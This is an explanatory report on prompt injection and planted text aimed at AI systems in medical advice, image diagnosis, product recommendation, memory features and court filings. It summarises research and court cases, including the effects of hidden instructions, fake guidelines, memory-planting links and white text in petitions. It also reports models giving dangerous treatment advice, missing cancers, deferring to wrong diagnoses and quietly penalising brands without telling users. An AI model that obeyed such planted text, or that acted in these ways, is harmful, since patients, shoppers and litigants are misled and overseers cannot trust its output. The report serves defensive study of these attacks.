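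In seven situations, the hidden text used details of the patient's case to make an unsuitable treatment sound sensible. In the five most dangerous, it cited invented guidelines or meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results). An attack succeeded if the model recommended an unsafe treatment, or one that doctors should not give that patient, in its fourth turn.

The models gave the harmful advice in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4 per cent) and in four of the 108 others (3.7 per cent), a steering effect of about 91 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it in every attacked conversation. The six attacks that failed were all on Claude 3 Haiku.

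The paper reports success in 33 of 36 conversations rated extremely harmful and 42 of 45 rated highly harmful, but it appears to have swapped the two results. It lists five extremely harmful situations, which make 45 conversations, and four highly harmful ones, which make 36. The failures are also consistent with a swap. Claude 3 Haiku refused three times to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy, which the paper rates as extremely harmful. Its other three refusals concerned opioids for coughs and flu-like illness, which are rated one level lower. The figure for extreme harm should therefore be 42 of 45, or 93.3 per cent.

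*MPIB* (2026), a benchmark for medical prompt injection, warns that success rates can mix trivial obedience, such as following a formatting request, with serious clinical harm. Lee and colleagues' definition of success excludes formatting, but it still counts recommending red ginseng for high blood pressure alongside recommending thalidomide in pregnancy. Five of the 12 situations promoted only ginseng, and all 45 of those attacks worked. Without them, the success rate is 57 of 63, or 90 per cent, so the ginseng cases raise the total only slightly.

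The harmful advice didn't always last. The patient asked about safety in the fifth turn, and the recommendation persisted in the sixth in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations: 61 of 72 with the two more vulnerable models, but only 14 of 36 with Claude 3 Haiku. Opioids were a special case because the models gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice even without hidden text, in 10 of 36 conversations. The rate with hidden text was 18 of 36, so the hidden text accounts for less than half of those 18 cases.

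In October 2025, the researchers tried the thalidomide conversation on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 and Gemini recommended the drug in all five runs with hidden text, and Claude did in four of five. None of the models recommended it in five runs without hidden text. With so few runs, the true rate for GPT-5 and Gemini could be as low as about 50 per cent, which would still be alarming for a drug that causes severe birth defects.

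In both experiments, the text entered through the patient's message, not a document. For the newer models, the researchers simulated malicious browser code that added hidden instructions to the start of the patient's first message. The instructions therefore appeared to be part of the patient's request, which the instruction hierarchy ranks above text from a file or web page. An attacker would need to control something between the patient and the model, such as a browser extension. Software with that much access could perhaps also change the answer on the screen without involving the model.

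Someone who poisons a document doesn't need access to the patient's computer, but does need the system to retrieve the document. *MPIB* covers this kind of attack, which places instructions in the medical knowledge base that a system searches before answering. Lee and colleagues' 94 per cent does not estimate how often that would work. Their forged research might carry over to search results better than their other hidden text, because a fake abstract looks much the same there as in a message, but they did not test this.

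### Instructions written on cancer images

Clusmann and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, three each for CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides and skin photographs, and asked the models to describe each image using a structured template.

The planted instruction told the model to report that the organ looked healthy. The researchers put it in the written prompt, in the image, or in another image shown just before. They excluded models that named the organ correctly less than half the time, and Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards blocked radiology images. That left four models from 2024, and the table shows how often each one missed the cancer. The last column gives the increase in missed cancers as a share of the largest possible increase.

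| Model | Cancers missed without planted text | Cancers missed with planted text | Increase (points) | Share of possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 35 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67 | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51 | 86% |

The planted text raised GPT-4o's miss rate more than Reka Core's, but only because GPT-4o missed fewer cancers without it. With the planted text, both models came equally close to missing every cancer.

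GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many cancers when the instruction was faint or tiny as when it was large and clear. But with faint text, Claude 3 Opus's miss rate fell from 69 to 14 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 58 to 33 per cent, probably because these two models couldn't read it. An instruction in an image that is hidden from the doctor may therefore be hidden from the model too, unlike white text in a résumé.

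All 18 images showed cancer, so the experiment did not test whether planted text would make a model report a tumour in a healthy patient. The models also received single images without a medical history, whereas a radiologist normally has a full series of scans.

These rates are now mainly of historical interest, but later models have also been vulnerable. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* measured accuracy on eight surgical prediction tasks. An attack in the written prompt cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 74 to 26 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80 to 45 per cent, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65 to 21 per cent. Attacks placed in the images had little effect if they appeared only early or only late, and had more effect the longer they lasted.

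The surgical study used different tasks, so it didn't retest the cancer images. Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, came closer to a retest by using the same arrangement of 18 cancer cases. They also tested MedGemma, a model built for medicine, because earlier work had left specialised models largely unexamined.

### False advice in discharge notes

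A false statement in a medical record can mislead a model without giving it any instruction. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They took real discharge notes, which summarise a hospital stay and recommend what to do next, and added one fabricated recommendation to each. One of these recommendations was for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

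Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai, where several of the researchers work, mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* and *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* both give 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

Dennstädt reports that the models accepted the false recommendation in 46.1 per cent of discharge notes, even though the prompt asked them to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information (*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*). The rate could be higher in ordinary use, where a hospital system asked only to summarise a note isn't told to look for errors.

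The models accepted only 8.9 per cent of health myths from Reddit. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the two sources contained different claims. A model could reject rectal garlic, one of the Reddit myths, more easily than a plausible tip about milk, regardless of who wrote them.

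A better test is to change how the prompt presents the same claim. Models accepted the claim more often when the prompt said an experienced senior clinician had confirmed it. When the prompt said many people supported the claim, acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points on average. Liu and colleagues' planted instructions also worked best when they claimed authority.

Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45 per cent on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25 per cent. GPT-4o accepted 10.6 per cent. A low rate is useful only if the model also accepts correct advice. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

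### Misleading notes from a colleague

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied false information that nobody had planted. They tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model suggested possible diagnoses and next steps, first from the case alone and then with a clinician's notes added. The researchers instructed the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

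In one condition, the notes contained expert reasoning and the correct diagnosis. In the other, the researchers removed the correct diagnosis and replaced the expert's next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. Other clinicians rated how much harm those steps could do. The researchers call these notes "adversarial", although the notes simulate an honest mistake.

The misleading notes reduced the share of answers containing the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. GPT-5's share fell from 75.5 to 65.1 per cent when it answered without first reasoning through the problem, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost about three points each.

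Models also repeated the harmful next steps. Across 20 runs, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9 per cent of the potentially fatal steps at least once. A step that a model includes in only 5 per cent of its answers has a 64 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs, so such percentages don't measure how often a single answer includes a harmful step.

The count also includes steps that a model would have suggested without the notes, so comparing its answers with and without them is a better measure of the notes' influence. At its high reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39 per cent of the mildly harmful steps by the original count. But when Lopez and colleagues compared its answers with and without the notes, the notes raised the average share of the clinician's harmful steps in an answer by no more than 0.51 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the same comparison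 showed a rise of 34.2 points.

### Why a system can't ignore the record

Ignoring all input would protect a medical system from misleading notes but make it useless. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, expert notes raised the share of answers with the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, nearly four times as much as misleading notes lowered it. On those averages, giving the model a clinician's notes would improve diagnosis unless more than about 79 per cent of notes were misleading.

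That calculation makes trusting the notes look better than it is. The expert notes contained the answer, so a model could gain just by copying it, and the misleading notes left out the correct diagnosis without arguing for a wrong one. The calculation also counts only diagnoses and leaves out harmful next steps. And someone who plants text would choose the cases where it does the most damage, so an average over ordinary mistakes would not measure that risk.

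Lopez and colleagues also measured how models respond when a clinician disputes their diagnosis. Without reasoning, GPT-5 corrected a wrong diagnosis in 86.4 per cent of cases when the clinician argued for the right one, but kept a correct diagnosis in only 54.3 per cent when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. With more reasoning, it was more resistant to both good and bad advice. It kept the correct diagnosis in 93.8 per cent of cases but accepted a valid correction in only 26.3 per cent. GPT-4o adopted the clinician's diagnosis almost every time, whether it was right or wrong.

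Medical knowledge can help a model reject only some false claims. A model could in principle use it to reject a recommendation to treat internal bleeding with milk, whichever patient's notes it appears in. But general medical knowledge doesn't establish whether a particular patient is allergic to penicillin or took a blood thinner this morning. A false entry about either may look exactly like a true one, and the system needs to act on the true ones. Checking such an entry requires another record, a test or a conversation with the patient.

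### What warnings and repeated answers achieved

Clusmann and colleagues tried to protect the image models they tested by telling them to answer ethically, by having a second copy of the model look for malicious content and review the first copy's answer, and by combining the two. None of these defences helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut successful attacks from 35 of the 54 scenarios (64.8 per cent) to 15 (27.8 per cent).

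Warnings have also reduced errors caused by false content. In a study described in Medical Economics (2025), Mount Sinai researchers gave six models 300 simulated cases containing invented diseases, laboratory values or clinical signs. Without a safeguard, models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in up to 83 per cent of cases. Klang told HIT Consultant (2025) that a one-line warning cut these errors "nearly in half". If that reduction applied to the worst result, the error rate would still have been above 40 per cent.

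Lopez and colleagues tested warnings about the clinician on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They told the models that the user was inexperienced, added a statement to the notes that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning, or did both. The table gives the average share of harmful steps the three models repeated after receiving misleading notes.

| Potential harm | At least once in 20 runs, no warning | At least once, with warnings | In more than half of runs, no warning | In more than half, with warnings |
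|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | 53.5% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Severe | 31.1% | 23.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| Death | 29.6% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

The warnings nearly stopped models from regularly repeating most harmful steps, but they helped least with the potentially fatal ones, mainly because of GPT-5. The percentages published for GPT-5 are consistent with a list of 27 potentially fatal steps, of which it repeated 11 at least once without a warning and between 10 and 14 with one.

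All three warnings restored the diagnostic accuracy that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost to the misleading notes, but the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were mixed. The warnings did not reduce the benefit of expert notes for any of the three models, so they partly resolve the dilemma between resisting bad advice and using good advice. But they work by identifying which text to doubt, which a clinician who feels unsure can do and a hospital that doesn't know about a planted sentence can't.

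The researchers also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. Across all 21 versions, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps from 32.1 to 5.3 per cent while keeping 73.1 per cent of the helpful steps. The starting figure again counts steps that appeared even once in 20 runs, so a clinician who would otherwise ask the model once should expect a smaller improvement. The method also removes only occasional errors. GPT-4o repeated 29.6 per cent of the potentially fatal steps in most runs, so the method would keep them. It would also keep errors caused by planted text as reliable as Lee and colleagues' attacks on GPT-4o-mini, which worked in all 36 conversations.

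For models that agree too easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask for the AI's opinion before entering their own, so they can compare two separate judgements. A clinician can hold back a colleague's opinion in the same way, but not a discharge note that the system has to summarise.

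## Product and company recommendations

A seller gains when an AI assistant recommends its product, whereas attackers in medicine often have no obvious motive. In February 2026, Microsoft security researchers reported that 31 companies in 14 industries had planted instructions to try to get AI assistants to recommend them. The researchers found over 50 distinct prompts while reviewing links in 60 days of email traffic. All the companies were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, in fields such as finance, health and legal services. One sold security products.

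### How a "Summarize with AI" button works

The companies put the instructions behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" and behind similar links. Each link opens an AI assistant with a request already filled in, and the assistant starts answering at once. The request includes an instruction to summarize the page and another to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

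This works only because many assistants now have a memory that stores a user's preferences and details for later conversations. If the assistant follows the instruction, it saves a note about the company. When the user later asks for advice in that field, the assistant may retrieve the note and treat it as the user's own preference. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a summary button on a blog, which plants such a note. Weeks later, having forgotten the click, she asks the assistant to research cloud suppliers and signs a contract worth millions with the one it strongly recommends.

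Users can see the instruction if they look. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes Microsoft screenshots in which the full request appears in the assistant's input box and hovering over the button reveals the link. But someone who expects a summary has little reason to check either.

The user also sends the company's instruction in her own message, without meaning to. The instruction hierarchy therefore gives it more authority than text from a web page, as in the medical experiment that altered patients' messages.

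In most of the prompts Microsoft quotes, companies ask the assistant to trust or cite a website, not to promote a product. The most aggressive prompts put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Companies need little skill to do this because free tools generate the links. One tool, CiteMET, is a ready-made code package for adding such buttons to a website.

### From an attempt to biased advice

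Microsoft counted attempts to bias recommendations, but it gives no success rate for any of the steps an attempt depends on. A person has to click the link, and the assistant has to store the instruction, then retrieve and use it later. Microsoft did show that an assistant can store the instruction. After a click on a button from an invented website, an assistant's saved memories listed that site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. Microsoft adds that the effect varied between assistants and changed over time.

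The count also doesn't measure how common the practice is, because the researchers looked at links in email, not websites. Every prompt they found contained a phrase such as "remember" or "in future conversations". Microsoft now advises companies to search for such links by keyword. If its researchers did the same, they would have missed prompts with different wording.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for planted memories, provides some experimental evidence on the last step. It filled memory systems with ordinary conversation history before testing them. The planted memories still had an effect, but it was weaker in every system because there were more stored items that could be retrieved instead. An assistant with years of saved conversations may therefore be harder to steer than a new one, although these tests used separate memory software, not the consumer assistants that the companies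 targeted.

A web page could also plant a memory without anyone clicking a special link. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an agent stores hidden text from a page as a fact and relies on it weeks later in an unrelated task. Microsoft also lists this method, but the commercial attempts it found used links.

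Microsoft says its Copilot assistant now filters known attack patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete saved memories. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce reported behaviour, but it gives no rates from before and after these changes. Separating outside content may also do little against these links, because they put a company's text in the user's message. The Decoder mentions a defence from Perplexity, an AI search company, but it protects browsing agents against manipulated web pages, not against these links.

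### The first experiments on AI search

Sellers can also try to influence an assistant through the pages it finds when someone asks for a recommendation. The assistant searches the web or a product catalogue, adds the results to its prompt and writes an answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it lets a seller put text into the prompt by editing a product page.

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) asked Llama-2, an open model from Meta, to recommend an affordable coffee machine from ten fictitious ones. It almost never suggested an expensive $199 machine until they added a short string of mostly meaningless text to that machine's description. A program had found the string by repeatedly replacing pieces of it to make the machine's name more likely to come first. In 200 runs with the string, the $199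 machine was usually the top recommendation.

When the researchers shuffled the products, however, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40 per cent of runs. They made it more reliable by also shuffling the products while searching for the string. Their method requires access to the model's internal calculations, which sellers don't have for most commercial assistants.

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested two deployed search tools, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They created 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news stories, planted instructions in some, and asked the tools for recommendations. When two cameras were comparable, Bing recommended the one whose page contained the planted instruction 2.5 times as often as the other.

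The seller's 2.5-fold advantage came from a drop in recommendations of the rival camera. Bing had always recommended both cameras before the researchers planted the text, so the seller's camera couldn't be recommended more often. Afterwards, Bing recommended the rival at most 40 per cent of the time. In a separate test against real brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, planted text raised the recommendation rate of invented cameras from 34.0 to 59.4 per cent. The rate for the real cameras was 57.9 per cent.

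The invented pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find, so the researchers named their own website in the request, which real shoppers wouldn't do. To check whether naming the site mattered, they planted text in a footnote on their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked highly. The planted claim was that this page was the only reliable source about the lab. Bing and three models on Perplexity passed on the claim in all 28 runs in which they read the page.

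The planted text can be on a page other than the seller's own. Nestaas and colleagues put an instruction on one news page for Bing to cite only a different, invented newspaper. It worked in at most 25 per cent of runs, but in 80 per cent of the successful runs Bing never mentioned the page that contained the instruction. A seller could therefore deny any connection with the text. The researchers told the affected companies about the attack in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was building further protections.

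### Getting through the search stage

These experiments mostly assumed that the assistant would find the altered page. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption and retested seven kinds of planted text, including Kumar and Lakkaraju's. The researchers built a three-stage system using product descriptions from Amazon. A search program found ten products, a language model reordered them and passed on the top five, and the model then recommended three. The researchers altered products that had ranked tenth after the reordering, which would not have reached the final stage without planted text.

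The table gives results for five of the seven kinds, averaged over two search methods. Success means the product was among the three recommendations.

| Planted text | Search still finds the product | Success if search is guaranteed to find it | Success in the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command to override the task | 59.3% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| Review-style text written by another model | 92.3% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
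| Reasoned argument written by another model | 94.8% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| Text refined by another model through many variants | 88.3% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's optimised string | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

The fixed command lost most of its effect because the added words made the description a poorer match for the shopper's query. The reasoned argument did better in the full system because it repeated the query, which helped the search program find it. An experiment that skips the search stage can therefore overstate or understate the effect of planted text.

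Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks like Kumar and Lakkaraju's mostly fail before they reach the model that writes the answer. Even when the search was guaranteed to find the product, the string succeeded only 1.3 per cent of the time, because the reordering stage stopped nearly all of these products. The study used one small model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers chose partly because it was easy to manipulate. The products also had no customer ratings or sales figures, and a commercial shopping assistant with that information could be harder to steer.

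### Planted instructions that backfire

Planted text can also harm the product it promotes. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave AI models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds and asked for a ranking. Four covered a product from Edifier, a lesser-known brand, and Paeng altered one of them. The table shows how often the Edifier earbuds came first or second. The persuasive claims included an emotional story and an unfounded statement that the product was number one.

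| Model | No planted text | Persuasive claims | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% |

The instruction helped the brand with GPT-4o-mini but hurt it with the two larger Claude models. GPT-5.4's preference for the brand also rose, from 24 to 82 per cent. But in that test Paeng also tripled the document's length, so the instruction may not explain the whole increase.

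Paeng argues that when the Claude models detect manipulation in one document, they penalize the whole brand. The Opus results fit this. Opus ranked the Edifier earbuds in the top two in 8 per cent of runs with the instruction present, and in 28 per cent when Paeng replaced the altered document with a review of another brand. For Sonnet, both figures were 8 per cent, so it may have only ignored the altered document, which is a reasonable response to tampering.

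None of the Claude models refused to answer or warned of a problem. They recommended other brands, so a shopper who saw only the ranking would not know that anything was wrong. When Paeng required Opus to state whether each document contained an injection, it identified the altered one every time and usually said it would judge the earbuds on their merits, but it still ranked them in the top two in only 4 per cent of runs.

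A company could exploit this by planting an instruction in a document about a competitor to make the competitor look like it is cheating. Paeng presents this as a possibility and did not test it on a live search service. The main Claude results come from 50 runs per condition with one product, and the effect was weaker with other brands. Sonnet's recommendations of Samsung earbuds rose slightly, though the change could be due to chance.

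The persuasive claims are a more immediate problem. They raised the rate for all four models, although the increases for GPT-4o-mini and Opus were small and could be due to chance. A seller who makes these claims without the instruction may avoid the penalty and still gain.

### A false web page and an altered photograph

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that a single web page can be enough to make chatbots repeat a false claim. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he spent about 20 minutes creating a page on his own website about the technology journalists who are best at eating hot dogs. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then repeated his claim to be an expert. They sometimes noted that the page might be a joke, but this seemed to stop after Germain added a line denying that it was satire. Futurism reports that Claude,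 Anthropic's assistant, was not fooled.

This was an unusually easy target, because almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists and no other page contradicted him. A page claiming to sell the best running shoes would compete with thousands of others. Even so, Harpreet Chatha, who runs a search consultancy, told the BBC that a company can publish a list of the best waterproof shoes, put its own brand first, and expect Google and ChatGPT to cite it. Whether an AI repeats a planted claim may depend more on how many independent pages cover the subject than on how the claim is worded.

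Sellers can also manipulate images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers subtly altered a photograph of a cheap watch so that models would represent it internally much like a Rolex. Before the change, every model they tested, including ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, recommended a more valuable watch. Afterward, all of them recommended the cheap one. An altered photograph affects recommendations much as planted text does, but a filter that checks only words would miss it.

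### When every seller plants text

Nestaas and colleagues also tested what happens when rivals copy each other. They had Bing and Perplexity choose among four products and varied how many of the pages contained planted instructions. A seller who hadn't planted instructions did better by adding them, no matter how many rivals already had. But when all the sellers did so, the assistants recommended each product less often than when none did.

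Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows an invented case with two sellers and 100 shoppers, some of whom buy nothing.

| | B does not plant text | B plants text |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not plant text** | A sells 40, B sells 40 | A sells 10, B sells 60 |
| **A plants text** | A sells 60, B sells 10 | A sells 25, B sells 25 |

If seller B plants no text, seller A can raise its sales from 40 to 60 by planting some. If B does plant text, A can raise its sales from 10 to 25 by doing the same. B has the same incentive, so both plant text and sell 25 each, although they would have sold 40 each if neither had.

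When several sellers plant instructions, they can all lose, because an assistant may recommend nothing, unlike a model that has to rank every job applicant. Claude 3 Opus often recommended nothing in this situation. Shoppers lose too, since they get either no recommendation or one that depends on which seller wrote the most effective text.

The dilemma exists only if planted text helps the seller who uses it. If every assistant reacted as Claude Opus did in Paeng's experiment, a seller would lose by planting instructions on its own page. But it could gain by planting them in documents about its rivals, so sellers might try to sabotage each other instead of promoting themselves.

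### Search optimisation and advertising

Companies have long designed pages to rank highly in search engines, a practice called search engine optimisation. *SafeGEO* (2026) describes generative engine optimisation, in which pages are rewritten for AI answers, as an extension of this practice. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites research by Aggarwal and colleagues showing that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can affect whether a page appears in an AI answer.

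Companies can also steer recommendations through posts on other people's websites. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) describes campaigns that spread many favourable posts and comments across platforms that AI systems often cite. In its example, a tourist asks an assistant what to do in Los Angeles, and the posts lead it to list a French dip sandwich among its top suggestions. The assistant may treat the posts as independent opinions even though one company arranged them all.

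*GEO-Bench* (2026) distinguishes planted text from acceptable optimisation by asking a model whether a product description contains text meant to influence an AI ranking rather than describe the product to a human reader. This includes commands to the AI, strings of nonsense, and exaggerated claims that tell a buyer nothing. Exaggerated claims are difficult to classify because sellers made them long before AI assistants existed.

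Nestaas and colleagues found that planted text worked better when it echoed the shopper's request. When the shopper asked for the best camera and the text called a camera the best one to buy, the assistant mentioned only that camera in 36 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 9 per cent for other combinations. Traditional search optimisation also encourages companies to match the words people search for. A shop that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" is following that advice, and someone would have to compare prices to know whether the claim is misleading. Planted text differs more clearly from search optimisation when it harms a rival, since Nestaas and colleagues knew of no established way to push a competitor down ordinary search results beyond removing links to it.

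A common scale would help regulators decide which claims matter. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) proposes measuring a claim by the price increase that cancels its effect. Suppose an assistant recommends two identical £40 kettles equally often, then favours the first once its page calls it a best-seller. If the seller has to raise the price to £46 to make the recommendations even again, the claim is worth £6, or 15 per cent of the original price. This method can distinguish between claims that might each win every time at equal prices, since one could be worth £2 and the other £20. The researchers applied it in 113,472 trials with seven models.

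Labelled advertising differs from planted text because shoppers know that someone paid for it and can be sceptical of it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has started selling advertising and has promised to keep it separate from ChatGPT's answers. That promise covers only the advertising OpenAI sells. A company that plants text pays OpenAI nothing and tries to get its message into the answer, where it has no label.

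## Hidden instructions in court filings

A party to a lawsuit is entitled to see and answer what the other side tells the court, and hidden text gets around that right. In November 2025, Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, raised the possibility of hidden instructions in filings as a thought exercise and said he hoped he would be wrong, according to a Mondaq article by the law firm Jones Walker. A lawyer in São Paulo filed a petition with a hidden instruction also in 2025, but the court did not find it until May 2026. Judges in Brazil and the United States have since punished lawyers and litigants for the practice.

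### What the courts' tools do

Planted text could have different effects depending on the tool's task. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, describes several of the systems in Brazilian courts. Since 2018, Victor has sorted appeals to the Supreme Federal Court (STF) by themes of "general repercussion", meaning questions that matter enough beyond the parties for that court to hear them. Sócrates analyses the meaning of appeals to the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for most non-constitutional questions. The STJ also has a generative system, STJ Logos. Galileu helps labour judges and their staff draft rulings, according to the Brazilian technology site Showmetech. The last column of the table is inferred from each tool's task, not from tests.

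| Tool | User | Task | What planted text might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor | STF | Sorts appeals by theme | The group an appeal lands in, which bears on whether the court hears it |
| Sócrates | STJ | Analyses the meaning of appeals | How the tool characterises an appeal |
| STJ Logos | STJ | Generates text | What the text includes, leaves out or favours |
| Galileu | Labour courts | Helps draft rulings | The reasoning or result in a draft |
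| A law firm's AI assistant | The opposing side | Summarises filings and drafts replies | How strong the reply is |

A hidden order to rule for one side would have little effect on a tool that only sorts appeals into categories, though hidden keywords could still put an appeal in the wrong group. A drafting tool is a better target. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026) describes a labour case in São Paulo in which two defence lawyers hid an order to write a judgment dismissing the claim. The judge fined them ten times the monthly minimum wage, or about R$16,200.

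A slanted summary is harder to catch than a slanted draft judgment, which a judge would at least read before signing. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the courts, lists the possible effects of planted text in *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (9 June 2026). Planted text could distort a summary, leave out a relevant argument, favour one side's case or change a case's priority. The CNJ warns that a summary can look impartial and still be contaminated.

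### Parauapebas, May 2026

On 12 May a labour court in Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará, fined two lawyers R$84,250, which was 10 per cent of the sum in dispute. They represented a worker claiming overtime, hazard pay and recognition as an employee. White text in their opening petition told any AI system to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, whatever other command it received.

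This instruction suits an opponent's AI assistant better than a judge's, because contesting a petition is the defendant's job. Accounts in English tend to miss this. Jones Walker describes the text as addressed to the court's AI, and another law firm's summary on Mondaq says the target was the court's "AI docketing tool". Sagin thinks the text could have affected the defendant, his lawyer or the court, depending on who used AI on the file.

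The lawyers disputed the fine. Tavares (2026) reports in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* that they publicly said they had meant to protect their client from AI itself. The wording of the hidden instruction fits this explanation poorly, because a feeble defence from the other side would have helped the client whether or not AI posed any threat to him.

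The defendant never responded, so there was no defence to weaken, and the worker won part of his claim by default. The judge held that this made no difference to liability. In the passages that Sagin quotes, the offence is complete once the lawyer files the document, and the court needs no proof of harm. The judge considered the absence of harm only when setting the fine, which was half the legal maximum. Brazil's procedural code normally leaves lawyers' discipline to the bar, but he held that the lawyers should pay because only a lawyer drafts a petition and professional independence does not protect sabotage. The Pará bar then suspended both lawyers for 30 days as a precaution.

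Accounts differ on whether the Galileu system or the judge found the hidden text. Showmetech and Jones Walker credit Galileu, and Jones Walker adds that the system stopped the passage before the model processed it. Sagin credits the judge, who noticed something odd in the document and changed the font colour to reveal the words. Both could be right if an alert from Galileu led the judge to look. Only Jones Walker's version, however, would show a court's system automatically screening out hidden text. Sagin says the public documentation of Brazilian court systems generally doesn't support the belief that they do this.

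### The inquiry at the Superior Court of Justice

More cases surfaced within days. The São Paulo petition, part of a lawsuit against a bank, contained an instruction for any AI agent to grant free legal aid and urgent relief and to summon the bank. On 19 May a judge ordered the lawyer to explain the instruction. His firm told Tavares that many people worked on its filings and that it was investigating where the text came from. On 29 May a judge in Ibirité, in Minas Gerais, fined another lawyer R$8,100 for an instruction to summarise an appeal in the claimant's favour. The opposing bank's lawyers had found that instruction on all 20 pages.

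The STJ opened a police inquiry and an administrative procedure on 20 May, after its technicians found hidden commands in petitions, Correio Braziliense reports. The court's then president, Herman Benjamin, said that its AI tool, STJ Logos, already had specific commands to stop such tricks from working. This assurance came from the court itself and did not cover outside chatbots that staff might use, or the tools of prosecutors and opposing lawyers.

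That same week, a group of lawyers from Brasília went to the offices of four STJ judges with 11 criminal cases that showed signs of the practice. The court had already decided all of them, according to GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026). If the lawyers were right, some hidden text stayed in the files until after judgment. GZH does not claim that the text affected any of the rulings.

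In September, two STJ panels dealt with hidden commands on the same day. One found an instruction to interpret a criminal appeal in the defence's favour and referred the matter to the bar and to federal prosecutors. The other fined a municipality 10 per cent of the value of its case because its attorney's appeal contained hidden white text. The Parauapebas judge, by contrast, had fined the lawyers rather than their client.

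### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing a medical company in Connecticut over access to health records, privacy and alleged discrimination. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion with tiny white text at the top and bottom. The text contained instructions for any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it, and to treat an earlier ruling by the court clerk as an error that needed correcting.

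Judge Walter Spader denied the motion after reading a printed copy. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that he noticed unusual white space on the printout and then found the instructions. He ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned against concealing text. Elliott hid text again after the warning, and on the morning of the hearing he filed a document with a hidden greeting and a link to a video.

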